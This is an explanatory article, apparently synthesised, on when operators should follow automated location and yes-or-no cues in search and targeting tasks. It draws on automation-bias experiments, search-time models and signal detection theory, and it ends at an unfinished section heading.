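# When Operators Should Follow an Automated Cue in Search and Targeting Tasks

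## What an automated cue is and what it means to follow one

An automated cue is a signal from a machine that marks where a target may be in an image or scene, or indicates whether a target is present. For example, suppose an operator is searching for a military truck in a drone photograph of a village, with a road and a few dozen vehicles and sheds. Two seconds after the photograph opens, software adds a red arrow pointing at a dark rectangle beside a barn, because the rectangle resembles the trucks in its training images. The rectangle may be a truck, or it may be a shed roof while the real truck is under trees at the far edge of the picture. The operator has to decide how to respond to the arrow, with more photographs still to search.

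Airport screeners, radiologists, factory inspectors and drivers all search complex scenes for targets. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* that people searching without help often have to inspect objects one by one, which is slow, and that they commonly miss targets. A cue can speed up the search by directing the eye to one object first. But the software has to infer which object that is, typically by comparing each one with a template of the target. Bad light, a cluttered scene or a weak algorithm can make the comparison wrong, and a plain arrow looks the same whether the cue is right or wrong.

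### Location cues, yes-or-no cues and systems that act

An arrow, a box around an object, and a highlighted spot on a small map in the corner of a display are all location cues. Warden and colleagues distinguish between arrows that stay fixed on the object as the viewer's head turns and maps that the viewer must mentally rotate to fit the scene. They also describe a cue that shows only a picture of the target, which helps the operator recognise it but does not show where to look.

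A yes-or-no cue applies to the whole image. For example, a tone sounds while the operator views an X-ray of a suitcase, or the word "target" lights up beside a photograph, and the operator still has to find the object. Many systems combine yes-or-no and location cues. They draw a box only when the software's evidence is strong enough, so an image without a box amounts to a "no target" message. The difference between the cues matters most when the operator wants to check them. A location cue gives the operator one object to inspect. Checking a "target" message without a location may require searching the entire image, and checking a "no target" message nearly always does.

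Both kinds of cue leave the action to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A cue belongs to the early stages because it directs attention or offers a diagnosis.

American military policy makes a similar distinction. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". It lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, provided the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. An intermediate class, the operator-supervised weapon, can select and engage targets by itself while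 a person watches and can stop it. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The same machine can either cue an operator or act on its own. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that when the drone identifies a possible target, an operator still makes the final call. When the drone is used that way, its identification is a cue. But if the operator approves every marked object within a second of seeing it, the software has done nearly all of the selecting, even though the operator has formally selected the target. The directive requires that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment",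 but Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition.

### What the operator can do

The operator looking at the photograph can follow the cue, check it or overrule it. Following it means acting as it indicates, by reporting a truck beside the barn. Checking it means zooming in on the rectangle and looking for wheels, a cab or a shadow of the right length before acting. Overruling it means treating the rectangle as a shed and either looking elsewhere or reporting that the image contains no truck.

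Checking a cue is a step toward following or overruling it. Warden and colleagues point out that the searcher has to compare the candidate with the target, often from a memory that has faded since the search began. A check can therefore fail. An operator who remembers the truck poorly may look straight at the shed and report a truck.

The operator can also set the cue aside in two other ways. One is to search the picture unaided, as if no arrow were there. This differs from overruling the cue, which means considering the marked object and rejecting it. The other is to wait for another source, such as a second pass by the drone, a colleague's opinion or a slower program that examines the image more thoroughly.

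Following is easy to overlook when the absence of an arrow means "no target". An operator who sees no arrow and opens the next photograph has followed the cue, just as one who reports the rectangle has followed the arrow.

### Why a reliable cue can be wrong most of the times it signals a target

A yes-or-no cue has four possible outcomes. It can signal "target" when a target is present (a hit) or when none is (a false alarm). It can signal "no target" when a target is present (a miss) or when none is (a correct rejection). The same terms describe the operator's answers, so the cue's hits and misses can be confused with the operator's.

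Suppose a drone unit collects 1,000 photographs, and 20 of them contain a truck. Prevalence, the share of cases that contain a target, is then 2%. Suppose also that the cue is correct for 90% of the photographs with a truck and 90% of those without one.

| Cue's message | Truck present | No truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Target" | 18 hits | 98 false alarms | 116 |
| "No target" | 2 misses | 882 correct rejections | 884 |
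| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The cue is correct on 900 of the 1,000 photographs (18 + 882). This share, 90%, is its reliability. Of the 116 photographs it marks "target", 18 contain a truck, so a "target" message is correct 15.5% of the time. A "no target" message is correct in 882 of 884 cases, or 99.8%. These two percentages are the cue's predictive values. A predictive value is the probability that a particular message is correct, given how common targets are.

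The false alarms outnumber the hits because the cue has so many more chances to produce them. One-tenth of 980 is a much larger number than nine-tenths of 20. If *p* is the prevalence, *h* the share of targets that the cue marks and *f* the share of non-targets that it marks by mistake, the predictive value of a "target" message is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the same cue and trucks in half of the photographs, the formula gives 90%. This cue's "target" messages are right more often than wrong only when prevalence is above 10%. Moving the same software from a place where trucks are common to one where they are rare therefore makes its "target" messages far less believable.

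A cue with a low predictive value can still be useful. A "target" message raises the chance that a photograph contains a truck from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 6, which is high enough to make looking worthwhile but too low to justify reporting a truck without looking. Reliability alone does not show whether a cue is useful in this way. A broken cue that marked every photograph "no target" would never find a truck, yet it would be correct on 980 out of 1,000 photographs, a reliability of 98%.

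One figure is enough to describe the accuracy of some location cues. If every scene contains exactly one target and the cue always marks exactly one object, each wrong cue is both a false alarm and a miss, because it marks a non-target and leaves the real target unmarked. Reliability and predictive value are then the same number. Such tasks are convenient in a laboratory, but their figures do not apply to jobs in which most images contain no target.

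### Trust and dependence

An operator's opinion of a cue does not always determine whether the operator uses it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person has something to lose. On their account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit, which they often do not. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in his or her own skill also matter. An operator who thinks poorly of the arrow may follow it anyway because the next photograph opens in four seconds, while one who thinks well of it may still check every time because a wrong report could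 get someone killed.

The behaviour goes by the name of dependence. Researchers divide it into compliance, which is acting when the cue signals a target, and reliance, which is holding back when the cue is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of automation.)

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed how closely people's trust in automation is related to their dependence on it. The correlation across people was low on average, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A warning against using trust as a proxy for dependence had already appeared in slides from a July 2021 National Academies event, based on an earlier study that Wickens co-authored. If this is right, operators' ratings of how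 much they trust a cue are weak evidence of whether they will check it.

Trust can still exceed what the automation can do, which Lee and See call overtrust, or fall short of it, which they call distrust. They add that trust can attach to a particular function of a system rather than to the whole. Given the figures in the table, it makes sense for an operator to have strong confidence in the drone unit's "no target" messages and considerable doubt about its "target" messages. A single level of trust based on the system's overall 90% reliability would be too low for the first and too high for the second.

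### Automation bias and disuse

Operators can rely on a cue too much or too little. Automation bias is accepting an automated recommendation without adequate checking, so that the operator repeats the machine's errors. The operator may act wrongly, as when they report the shed as a truck because the arrow points there, or fail to act, as when they overlook a truck in plain view because no arrow appears. Disuse is giving a cue less weight than its accuracy warrants, for instance by switching it off or rejecting its messages out of habit.

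In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley discussed disuse alongside "misuse", their term for relying too much on automation, which includes automation bias. Lee and See illustrate both with cases from outside visual search. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

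According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, and many occur because designers set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. The table describes such a cue. An operator who has seen 98 false alarms for 18 hits may well stop looking at the marked photographs, and would then miss most of the trucks.

A single bad outcome is not enough to establish misuse or disuse, because both are judged against what a well-informed operator would have done with the same cue, time and stakes. An operator who follows all 884 "no target" messages will miss two trucks, yet that may be the best policy available, because finding them would mean searching 884 photographs. Rejecting a "target" message after a careful look is not disuse merely because the cue is correct on 90% of all photographs, since "target" messages were correct only 15.5%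 of the time. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) identifies causes of both errors that include failing to notice that there is a choice between the machine and manual work, and misjudging how useful each would be.

### What the choice depends on

The standard depends on the probability that the cue is right, the time each option takes, and how much harm each kind of error does. That probability is the predictive value of the message on the screen, given the prevalence of targets where the operator is working. For an operator who can also see the image, it is only a starting point. How much a look at the image should change the estimate depends on how well the operator can tell trucks from sheds (sensitivity) and how much evidence the operator requires before reporting a truck (the cutoff).

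When an operator has no time to look, the right choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Following all 116 "target" messages produces 98 false reports, while overruling them all misses 18 trucks. Following them is better only if a missed truck is more than about 5.4 times (98/18) as bad as a false report. That might be true for a unit that sends a second drone to look at each reported truck, but a unit that fires on each report should not follow them all unless it gives very little weight to hitting a shed and whoever is inside.

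The calculation changes if the operator has time to check the photographs. If searching one photograph takes 30 seconds, the operator can search the 116 marked ones in 58 minutes and find up to 18 trucks. Searching all 1,000 without the cue would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, of which 7 hours and 22 minutes would go to the 884 unmarked photographs, which contain two trucks. Whether finding those two is worth the extra time depends on what the trucks are carrying. Waiting for a better source also takes time. The delay between the start of the task and the arrival of the cue is the source's latency, and a truck may drive away during it.

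## How a cue that points to a location speeds search, and what happens when it is wrong

A simple model of visual search gives the time saved by a correct location cue and, with a small extension, the time lost to a wrong cue when the operator notices the error. In experiments, many operators do not notice the error and quickly give a wrong answer.

### How much time a correct cue saves

The serial search model assumes that a person inspects objects one at a time and stops on finding the target. On average the target turns up after the person has inspected half of the other objects, so

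unaided search time = *a* + *nT*/2.

Here *n* is the number of non-targets in the scene, and *T* is the time it takes to inspect one object and decide that it is not the target. The constant *a* covers the work that does not depend on the number of objects, which is confirming that a candidate really is the target and making the response. A cue that is always right leaves only one object to inspect:

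perfectly cued search time = *a* + *T*.

*Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 24 people searched a room for one of 32 objects built from toy blocks. They wore a headset that could draw an arrow over the real scene. Searching took 10.2 seconds without help and 4.87 seconds with an arrow that was always right. Let *T* be the time to inspect one object and *a* the time to confirm the target and respond. If people inspect 16 objects on average without the arrow and one with it, the rounded times give *a* + 16*T* = 10 and *a* + *T* = 5, so *T* is about 0.33 seconds and *a* about 4.7 seconds. Nearly all of the cued time therefore went on confirming and responding, which the arrow does not shorten.

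A perfect cue shortens the search by (*n*/2 − 1)*T*, so it saves more time when there are more objects. With the same values of *a* and *T*, it saves 1.7 seconds among 12 objects and 16 seconds among 100.

Warden's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (2024), measured this growth. In the first of three experiments, 47 students searched photographs of open terrain on a very wide monitor for a particular rock, log or piece of metal or plastic. Without a cue, they took 3.9 seconds with 12 objects in the scene, 4.9 with 24 and 6.3 with 37. Each extra object added about 0.095 seconds, which puts *T* near 0.19 seconds and *a* near 2.8 seconds. With these values, the model predicts a search time of about 3.0 seconds with a perfect cue. Students took 2.4 to 2.9 seconds when the cue was always right and marked the exact object.

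With a perfect cue, search time should not depend on the number of objects, but average cued times rose from 2.8 to 3.6 seconds as the number of objects increased. That average includes some vague and wrong cues. The students also had to watch for explosive devices that were never cued, so they had reason to look beyond the cued location.

Not every search is serial. A searcher sees a red truck among grey sheds at once, so an arrow pointing to it would save almost no time. Searchers can also skip objects of the wrong colour or size, which makes the effective *n* smaller than the number of objects in view. If the scene contains no target, an unaided searcher has to inspect all *n* objects before saying so, which takes *a* + *nT*.

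### When the cue is sometimes wrong

Suppose the cue marks the target with probability *p*, and the operator inspects the marked object and always recognises whether it is the target. When the cue is right, the search takes *a* + *T* as before. When it is wrong, the operator has spent *T* on the marked object and then has to begin a full search, which brings the total to *a* + *T* + *nT*/2. The average is

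*a* + *T* + (1 − *p*)*nT*/2.

With 32 objects and the values from the 2022 experiment, search takes an average of 5.9 seconds with a cue that is right 83% of the time, and 10 seconds without a cue. The cue saves time whenever *p* is greater than 2/*n*, which here means it must be right in more than 1 in 16 trials. When the cue is wrong, the object it points to may take several seconds to reject, instead of a third of a second, if it closely resembles the target. Three extra seconds on those 17% of trials would add about half a second to the average.

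So a mediocre cue is well worth checking, provided that the operator catches its errors. The operator does this during confirmation, which is part of *a*, the largest part of the cued time. An operator in a hurry therefore has a strong incentive to cut confirmation short, which makes every search faster but also means accepting the cue's errors.

### What happened when the arrow pointed at a lookalike

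In a 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues tested how 56 psychology students at Colorado State University responded to wrong cues. Each student sat facing a half-circle of 48 toy-block objects on shelves, tables and the floor. A headset showed a picture of the target for five seconds. The student then searched for the target and selected an object by looking at it and pressing a button.

Each student completed 12 trials without a cue and 12 with each of three cues: an arrow fixed on the object, a small overhead map of the room with the object highlighted (the minimap), and a picture of the target that stayed in view (the icon). The cues were always right for 28 students. For the other 28, they were right on 10 of every 12 trials (83% reliability), and the instructions warned these students that the cues might not be fully reliable.

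Wrong cues were hard to catch because the arrow or minimap marked a foil, an object that differed from the target in only two ways, such as colour and shape. The target was not in the room on these trials, and the correct response was to select a blue practice block that stood for "not present".

The arrow produced the fastest searches. The minimap was about two seconds slower because it requires mental rotation. Students with the icon were slower than students with no cue. They still had to look for the object, and having the icon in view probably encouraged them to compare it carefully with each candidate.

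Unaided accuracy was about 65%. A correct arrow raised it to 89%, and a wrong arrow lowered it to 13%. The icon changed accuracy less, to 80% when it was correct and 43% when it was wrong. One sentence in the paper reports 57% as the accuracy with a wrong icon, but 57% is the error rate.

Each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, so the 13% is about 7 correct answers out of 56, and the 43% is about 24 out of 56. The gap between the arrow and the icon is too large to be chance, but the percentages are rough. Two errors per cue also can't show how people would behave after a week of seeing the arrow go wrong.

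Warden and colleagues attribute the collapse in accuracy to automation bias, and suggest that the arrow was especially compelling because it seemed to be part of the real scene. The minimap results are evidence against that second claim, because accuracy was almost the same with a wrong minimap as with a wrong arrow, even though the minimap stayed fixed on the display and looked nothing like part of the room. The harm seems to have come from marking the wrong location, regardless of how the mark looked.

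It is also hard to tell how many students failed to check. Responses were slower when the arrow was wrong, which suggests that at least some students hesitated over the foil. But they had to check it from memory, while the icon users had the picture in front of them, so a student whose memory had faded would have selected the foil, as would one who never checked. Some unaided searchers would presumably have selected it too, but the 65% baseline does not show how many because it comes mostly from trials where the target was present.

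If poor memory was much of the problem, showing the target's picture beside the arrow should help. Warden later paired an icon with location cues, but left these combined cues out of the analysis of wrong cues.

### Would following every arrow have been better?

The students with the 83% arrow saw five right arrows for each wrong one. Their average accuracy was therefore

(5/6 × 89%) + (1/6 × 13%) = 76%.

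A student who always selected whatever the arrow marked would have scored 83%. The students scored lower than this because they accepted most of the wrong arrows and also failed on 11% of the trials on which the arrow was right. Right arrows were so much more common that these failures lowered their score by 9 percentage points, while catching wrong arrows raised it by only 2.

In general, let *r* be the share of right cues on which the operator ends up with the wrong answer, and *w* the share of wrong cues on which the operator still reaches the right one. Overall accuracy is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*w*. This is higher than *p*, the score from following every cue, only if

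*w*/*r* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

For a cue that is correct 83% of the time, the right-hand side is 5. Checking is therefore more accurate than always following the cue only if the operator corrects wrong cues at more than five times the rate at which he or she rejects correct ones. The arrow users' ratio was 13 to 11, or about 1.2, so any checks they made barely distinguished correct arrows from wrong ones.

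Distrust of a fallible cue probably explains only part of the spoiled trials. Students whose cues were always right, and who knew it, still scored only about 92% with the best cue. They had been told to confirm each object anyway, and they must have misjudged some objects or pressed the button while looking at a neighbouring one. People also commonly accept too many wrong cues and reject too many right ones with other kinds of cue.

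Accuracy weights all errors equally. If each correct arrow the students rejected meant a missed target and each wrong arrow they accepted meant a false report, their behaviour would be better than blind following when a false report was more than about 4.2 times as bad as a miss. A unit that fires on what it reports might well accept that ratio, though improving the check on the arrows would be better still.

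### Errors that are easier to catch

In the dissertation's experiments, a wrong cue marked another object from the scene instead of a purpose-built lookalike, and the real target was still present. An operator who noticed the error could still find the target, as the extended search model assumes. The cues were again right either always or 83% of the time, and every student worked with both reliability levels.

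In the second experiment, 33 students wore a headset whose display covered 43 degrees of a scene about 157 degrees wide, so many of the 18 objects were out of view until the student turned. In the third, 40 students in virtual reality moved along a dirt path with 22 objects beside it. The table compares accuracy in these experiments with accuracy for the 2023 arrow. The last column combines right and wrong cues five to one, so following every cue would have scored 83% throughout.

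| Experiment | No cue | Right cue | Wrong cue | Overall with 83% cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow, 2023 | 65% | 89% | 13% | 76% |
| Wide monitor, 2024 | 87% | 97% | 75% | 94% |
| Headset, 2024 | 75% | 97% | 49% | 89% |
| Virtual reality, 2024 | 55% | 87% | 42% | 79% |

On the monitor and in the headset, students did better than the cue alone and better than they did without it. In virtual reality, they did slightly worse than the cue alone. Checking the cue helped when students could do the task reasonably well without it, but not when their unaided accuracy was low or the wrong object had been designed to deceive. In every experiment, students were less accurate with a wrong cue than with no cue.

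The response times fit the extended model fairly well. On the monitor, students took 5.5 seconds when the cue was wrong, slightly longer than the 5.0 seconds of unaided search, as expected if they rejected the marked object and started again. In the headset, they took 7.0 seconds when the cue was wrong, less than the 8.6 seconds of unaided search, which makes sense if about half of them accepted the wrong object and stopped searching. A short response time after a wrong cue may therefore mean that the operator accepted the wrong object.

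Warden focused on dual cues, which combine a broad indication of direction with an exact mark on the object. People searched faster with dual cues than with single cues in all three experiments, but most of the benefit came from the exact mark. Adding the broad cue to the exact mark sped up search only in the headset, where the average time fell from 4.8 to 4.0 seconds. A headset wearer cannot see an arrow hovering over an object that is outside the display, and a broad cue shows which way to turn to find it.

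A line running from the centre of the view to the object both shows which way to look and marks the object. When the headset's cues were always correct, students took 2.9 seconds with the line and 5.7 seconds with an arrow over the object. NUILab, which worked on the headset studies, reports that such a line also saved 7.47 seconds when people searched all around themselves for several targets, a task it described in a 2025 conference paper.

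When dual cues were wrong, they misled people a little more than single cues did. The difference was clear in virtual reality but small when Warden pooled all three experiments. Both parts of a dual cue came from one judgment by the software, so when one marked the wrong object, the other did too. The second mark was therefore no evidence that the first was right, although it may have looked like agreement. Graded highlighting, which varies the mark with the software's confidence, would give operators a reason to check some marks more closely than others.

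### Targets that the cue does not mark

A cue can mark an object correctly and still contribute to an error if the operator overlooks something more important nearby. Attentional tunnelling means focusing on one source of information for so long that one misses others. The serial search model suggests why a cue might cause this. An unaided searcher inspects half of the scene on average before finding the target and may come across a second threat, whereas a searcher with a perfect cue inspects only the marked object and is less likely to notice another.

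In a series of military studies around 2000, cues helped people find the marked targets but drew their attention away from unmarked ones. In one study, a head-mounted display marked the ordinary targets people were searching for, but not a nuclear weapon that occasionally appeared in the scene.

Warden and colleagues describe a 2001 follow-up by Yeh and Wickens in which soldiers used a cue that was 85% reliable, shown either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a head-mounted one. The head-mounted arrow helped more when it was right and hurt performance more when it marked a non-target. Warden and colleagues also report that participants accepted wrongly marked objects as targets 40% of the time. This is far below the failure rate with the 2023 arrow and close to the dissertation's results, which again suggests that the rate depends heavily on how hard the errors are to see.

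Yeh and Wickens also found that an unreliable cue caused less tunnelling than a perfect one, perhaps because people who could not fully trust the cue kept looking around. If so, an occasional error has a small benefit that does not show up in measures of performance on the marked targets.

The dissertation's attempts to reproduce the tunnelling effect mostly failed. On about one trial in six, an improvised explosive device such as a landmine or pipe bomb appeared along with the ordinary target. Students knew that the device took priority and that no cue would mark it. On the monitor, they missed 48% of these devices when a cue marked the ordinary target and 43% when there was no cue. Students missed more devices with a cue in all three experiments, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of them or in the pooled data. The pooled estimate ranged from 1 percentage point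 fewer misses with a cue to 10 points more.

That range is consistent with a moderate effect. The layout of the scenes may also have hidden such an effect. On the monitor and in virtual reality, the explosive device was always close to the ordinary target, so a correct cue drew the student's eyes toward it. A device on the far side of the scene would be a harder test. Students missed nearly half of the devices on the monitor even without a cue to distract them, so most of those misses must have another cause, perhaps how seldom the devices appeared.

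### Stopping the search too early

A cue can affect when people give up as well as where they look, as in tunnelling. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked 163 people, nearly all online, to look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue. Each image had 12 letters, and a third of the images contained a T.

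One group saw no cues. The other two groups saw a red circle around a letter in some images. When a T was present, the circle marked it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. The rest of the time, it marked an L. When there was no T, the circle appeared around an L in half of the images. Nobody told the participants how accurate the circles were.

Overall, people who saw the accurate circles found 78% of the targets, compared with 63% for people without cues. But when the circle marked an L and the T was elsewhere, they found only 42%. People who saw the inaccurate circles found 62% of the targets that the circle had missed, close to the 63% found without cues.

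Response times suggest the reason is that people stopped searching early. When there was no T and the circle marked an L, people with accurate circles took 3.3 seconds to answer "absent", compared with 4.5 seconds for people with inaccurate circles and 4.4 seconds for people without cues. People with accurate circles also took only 3.5 seconds to answer "absent" when no circle appeared, so most of the speed-up came from a general habit of searching less. Seeing a circle on a non-target shortened the search by a further quarter of a second.

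This behaviour was more reasonable than it looks, because participants had a fair idea of how likely a T was to remain and searched accordingly. Of every 300 images, 100 contain a T. The accurate circle marks an L in 25 of those 100 and in another 100 images with no T. Once a person has rejected the circled letter, the chance that a T is present elsewhere is therefore 25 in 125, or 20%, down from 33% before the search began. The inaccurate circle marks an L in 75 of the images with a T and 100 without, so the chance rises to 75 in 175, or 43%. Participants' own estimates were 23% for the accurate circle and 37% for the inaccurate one.

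Whether participants searched enough depends on how serious a miss is. In every 100 targets, they found about 20 more because the accurate circles marked them, but missed about 5 because the circles discouraged further search. In a laboratory task paid by the session, saving a second per image may be worth missing 5 letters in every 100. A person searching for tumours or explosives should probably keep looking, since an extra second matters little compared with a miss. It is therefore sensible to treat the rest of the image as unsearched after rejecting a mark. The extended model also assumes that the operator does a full search after an error.

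### How precisely a cue must point

A cue can also identify the right target but point slightly away from it, for example because the headset is badly calibrated or because the viewer sees the arrow from an angle at which it lines up with a neighbouring object. The search model gives a rough estimate of the resulting delay. An imprecise cue narrows the search to the objects within its margin of error, so *n* becomes the number of objects in that zone. A one-degree error therefore slows the search much more if the zone holds thirty trucks than if it holds one.

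Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, tested how a location cue's accuracy affects search with 29 US Army soldiers. Each soldier used a simulated infrared sensor to search a 60-degree arc of standing figures for the one holding a rifle, with a limit of 60 seconds. The figures stood between 0.5 and 20 metres apart, at one of three ranges. The cue was exact, off by 1, 3 or 5 degrees, or absent.

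Every cue improved on unaided search, including the one that was 5 degrees off, because even a poor cue ruled out most of the arc. At the farthest range, soldiers found 71% of the targets unaided, 94.5% with the 5-degree error and 99% with an exact cue. The 5-degree cue also saved them 12.9 seconds per search at that range.

Cue precision mattered more as the task became harder. At the closest range, a 5-degree error added only 0.3 seconds compared with an exact cue, a difference that could be due to chance. At the farthest range, a 5-degree error added 8.4 seconds and a 1-degree error added 3.1 seconds.

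Crowding had a similar effect. At the farthest range, with figures half a metre apart, a 1-degree error put about 35 people between the cued spot and the rifleman, and a 5-degree error put about 175 there. With figures 20 metres apart, the numbers were about one and four. An exact cue cut the average search time at this range from 49 to 21 seconds in the most crowded scenes and from 30 to 16 seconds in the emptiest. Across all ranges, cues saved more time in crowded scenes than in sparse ones only if they were exact or off by 1 degree.

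The results for the 1-degree cue may be too favourable. Graybeal and colleagues counted a response as correct if it fell within 1.35 degrees of the rifleman. A soldier who selected the figure under a cue that was 1 degree off would have been marked correct, even if dozens of unarmed people stood between that figure and the target. Every scene also contained a rifleman, and the cue was always meant for him, so the experiment tested the effect of imprecise cues but not of false alarms.

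A cue's precision is therefore best judged by how many plausible targets fall within its margin of error. An arrow that is 10 metres off is good enough for finding a truck in an empty field, but in a car park it will point at another vehicle. In the car park, a circle as wide as the error may be safer because it does not single out one vehicle. Earlier laboratory work by Greenwood and Parasuraman, which Warden reviews, supports this choice. Small, precise cues worked best when cues were reliable, and larger, less precise ones worked best when cues were unreliable.

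## How accurate a yes-or-no cue must be before it should override the operator's own judgment

When a yes-or-no cue conflicts with an operator's own judgment of an image, the operator should usually follow whichever is more accurate, provided that targets are as common as non-targets and that misses and false alarms are equally bad. Even then, an operator with an unusually strong impression should sometimes overrule a cue that is much more accurate overall. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, shows how strong that impression has to be.

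### Evidence and the cutoff

Suppose the operator looks at a drone photograph and has some sense of how strongly it suggests a truck. Signal detection theory represents this impression as a number, *x*. Photographs with a truck tend to produce higher numbers, but a truck under trees may produce a low one, and a shed with a truck-shaped shadow may produce a high one. Over many photographs, the numbers form two overlapping distributions, one for photographs with a truck and one for those without. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) sets out the standard version of the theory, which assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same spread.

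Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. If zero lies midway between them, the truck curve peaks at *d′*/2 and the other at −*d′*/2. The operator reports a truck when *x* is above the cutoff, *c*, so

hit rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*).

Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

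An operator with a *d′* of 1.5 and a cutoff of 0 finds 77% of the trucks and reports a truck in 23% of the photographs that have none. Lowering the cutoff to −0.5 raises the hit rate to 89% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.5 lowers the two rates to 60% and 11%. The operator tells trucks from sheds equally well in all three cases, and only the mix of errors changes.

The best cutoff depends on how common trucks are. At any value of *x*, the height of the truck curve divided by the height of the other curve is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that impression is with a truck than without one. For these curves it equals e^(*d′x*). By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a truck after looking are the likelihood ratio times the odds before looking, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the prevalence. An operator who wants to be right as often as possible should report a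 truck whenever the result is above 1. The likelihood ratio must therefore exceed

β = (1 − *p*)/*p*, which puts the cutoff at *c* = ln β / *d′*.

If half of the photographs contain a truck, β is 1 and the cutoff is 0. If photographs with a truck are half as common as those without one, the evidence must favour a truck by at least 2 to 1.

### Moving the cutoff with the cue's message

A cue's message changes the odds of a truck before the operator weighs the photograph. In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed that the operator should therefore use two cutoffs, one for each message. The rule is the same as before, except that the probability of a target given the message replaces the prevalence:

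β = [1 − *p*(signal | cue)] / *p*(signal | cue), and again *c* = ln β / *d′*.

"Signal" here means a target. After a "target" message, *p*(signal | cue) is that message's predictive value. After a "no target" message, it is 1 minus that message's predictive value. *Influence of Correlated Visual Cues on Auditory Signal Detection*, by Kinchla, Townsend and colleagues, contains a forerunner of the rule. In its model, when visual cues are correlated with a sound, the listener's bias differs from cue to cue, but the listener's sensitivity to the sound does not change.

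Suppose that half of the photographs contain a truck, and that the cue marks 90% of the photographs with a truck and 10% of those without one. The operator's *d′* is 1.5. After a "target" message, the probability of a truck is 90%, so β is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the cutoff is −1.46. After a "no target" message, the cutoff is +1.46. The operator should therefore follow either message unless the evidence in the photograph favours the opposite answer by more than 9 to 1.

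To find how well this works, the operator's results after each message have to be averaged. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formulas. If the cue's hit rate is *h* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, and the two cutoffs are *c*₊ after "target" and *c*₋ after "no target", then

combined hit rate = *h*Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*₊) + (1 − *h*)Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*₋)

combined false-alarm rate = *f*Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*₊) + (1 − *f*)Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*₋).

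In the example, these come to 91.2% and 8.8%, for an accuracy of 91.2%. The operator alone scores 77.3% and the cue alone 90%.

The ideal operator is only slightly more accurate than the cue alone, because the operator should rarely overrule it. In 1,000 photographs, the operator's unaided answer would differ from the cue's message 281 times, and the cue would be right in 204 of those cases. The ideal operator would overrule the cue in only 36 of them, correcting 24 errors and introducing 12. An operator who overruled it in all 281 would be right 77% of the time, the same as without the cue.

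The table gives the same calculation for cues of different accuracy, each with equal rates of misses and false alarms. The operator's *d′* is 1.5 throughout.

| Cue's accuracy | Best combined accuracy | Evidence needed to overrule | Share of messages overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78.1% | 1.5 to 1 | 37% |
| 70% | 80.6% | 2.3 to 1 | 24% |
| 77.3% | 83.5% | 3.4 to 1 | 15% |
| 90% | 91.2% | 9 to 1 | 4% |
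| 95% | 95.2% | 19 to 1 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99 to 1 | 0.02% |

The case for letting the cue override the operator grows gradually with the cue's accuracy, with no sharp cutoff. Above 77.3% accuracy, the cue is the better guide if the operator has only a yes-or-no judgment to weigh against it. At 95%, an operator of this skill can improve on the cue by only about 2 photographs in 1,000.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found across many pairings of a person and an aid that the benefit of combining them was largest when the two were about equally sensitive. With a *d′* of 1 each, they could reach about 1.3 together. Adding an aid with a *d′* of 0.5 to the same person raised sensitivity only to about 1.08, and adding the person to an aid with a *d′* of 2 raised it only to about 2.06.

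These are best cases, and a small gain is easy to lose. If the operator in the example moves the cutoffs only half as far as the rule requires, accuracy falls to 89%, which is worse than following every message. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that moving the cutoffs too little does the most damage when the cue is much better than the operator, and moving them too far does the most damage when the cue is much worse. Moving them too little seems to be common with good cues, since *Leaving money on the table* reports that people fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task most difficult.

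The rule also assumes the message changes only the cutoff. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment suggesting that people may look more carefully after an alert, which would raise their *d′* on those trials. A box around the suspect object could also raise *d′* by showing the operator where to look. In either case, the operator's own evidence after a "target" message would be better than the example assumes, so the operator would be right to overrule the cue more often.

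### Simpler strategies for comparison

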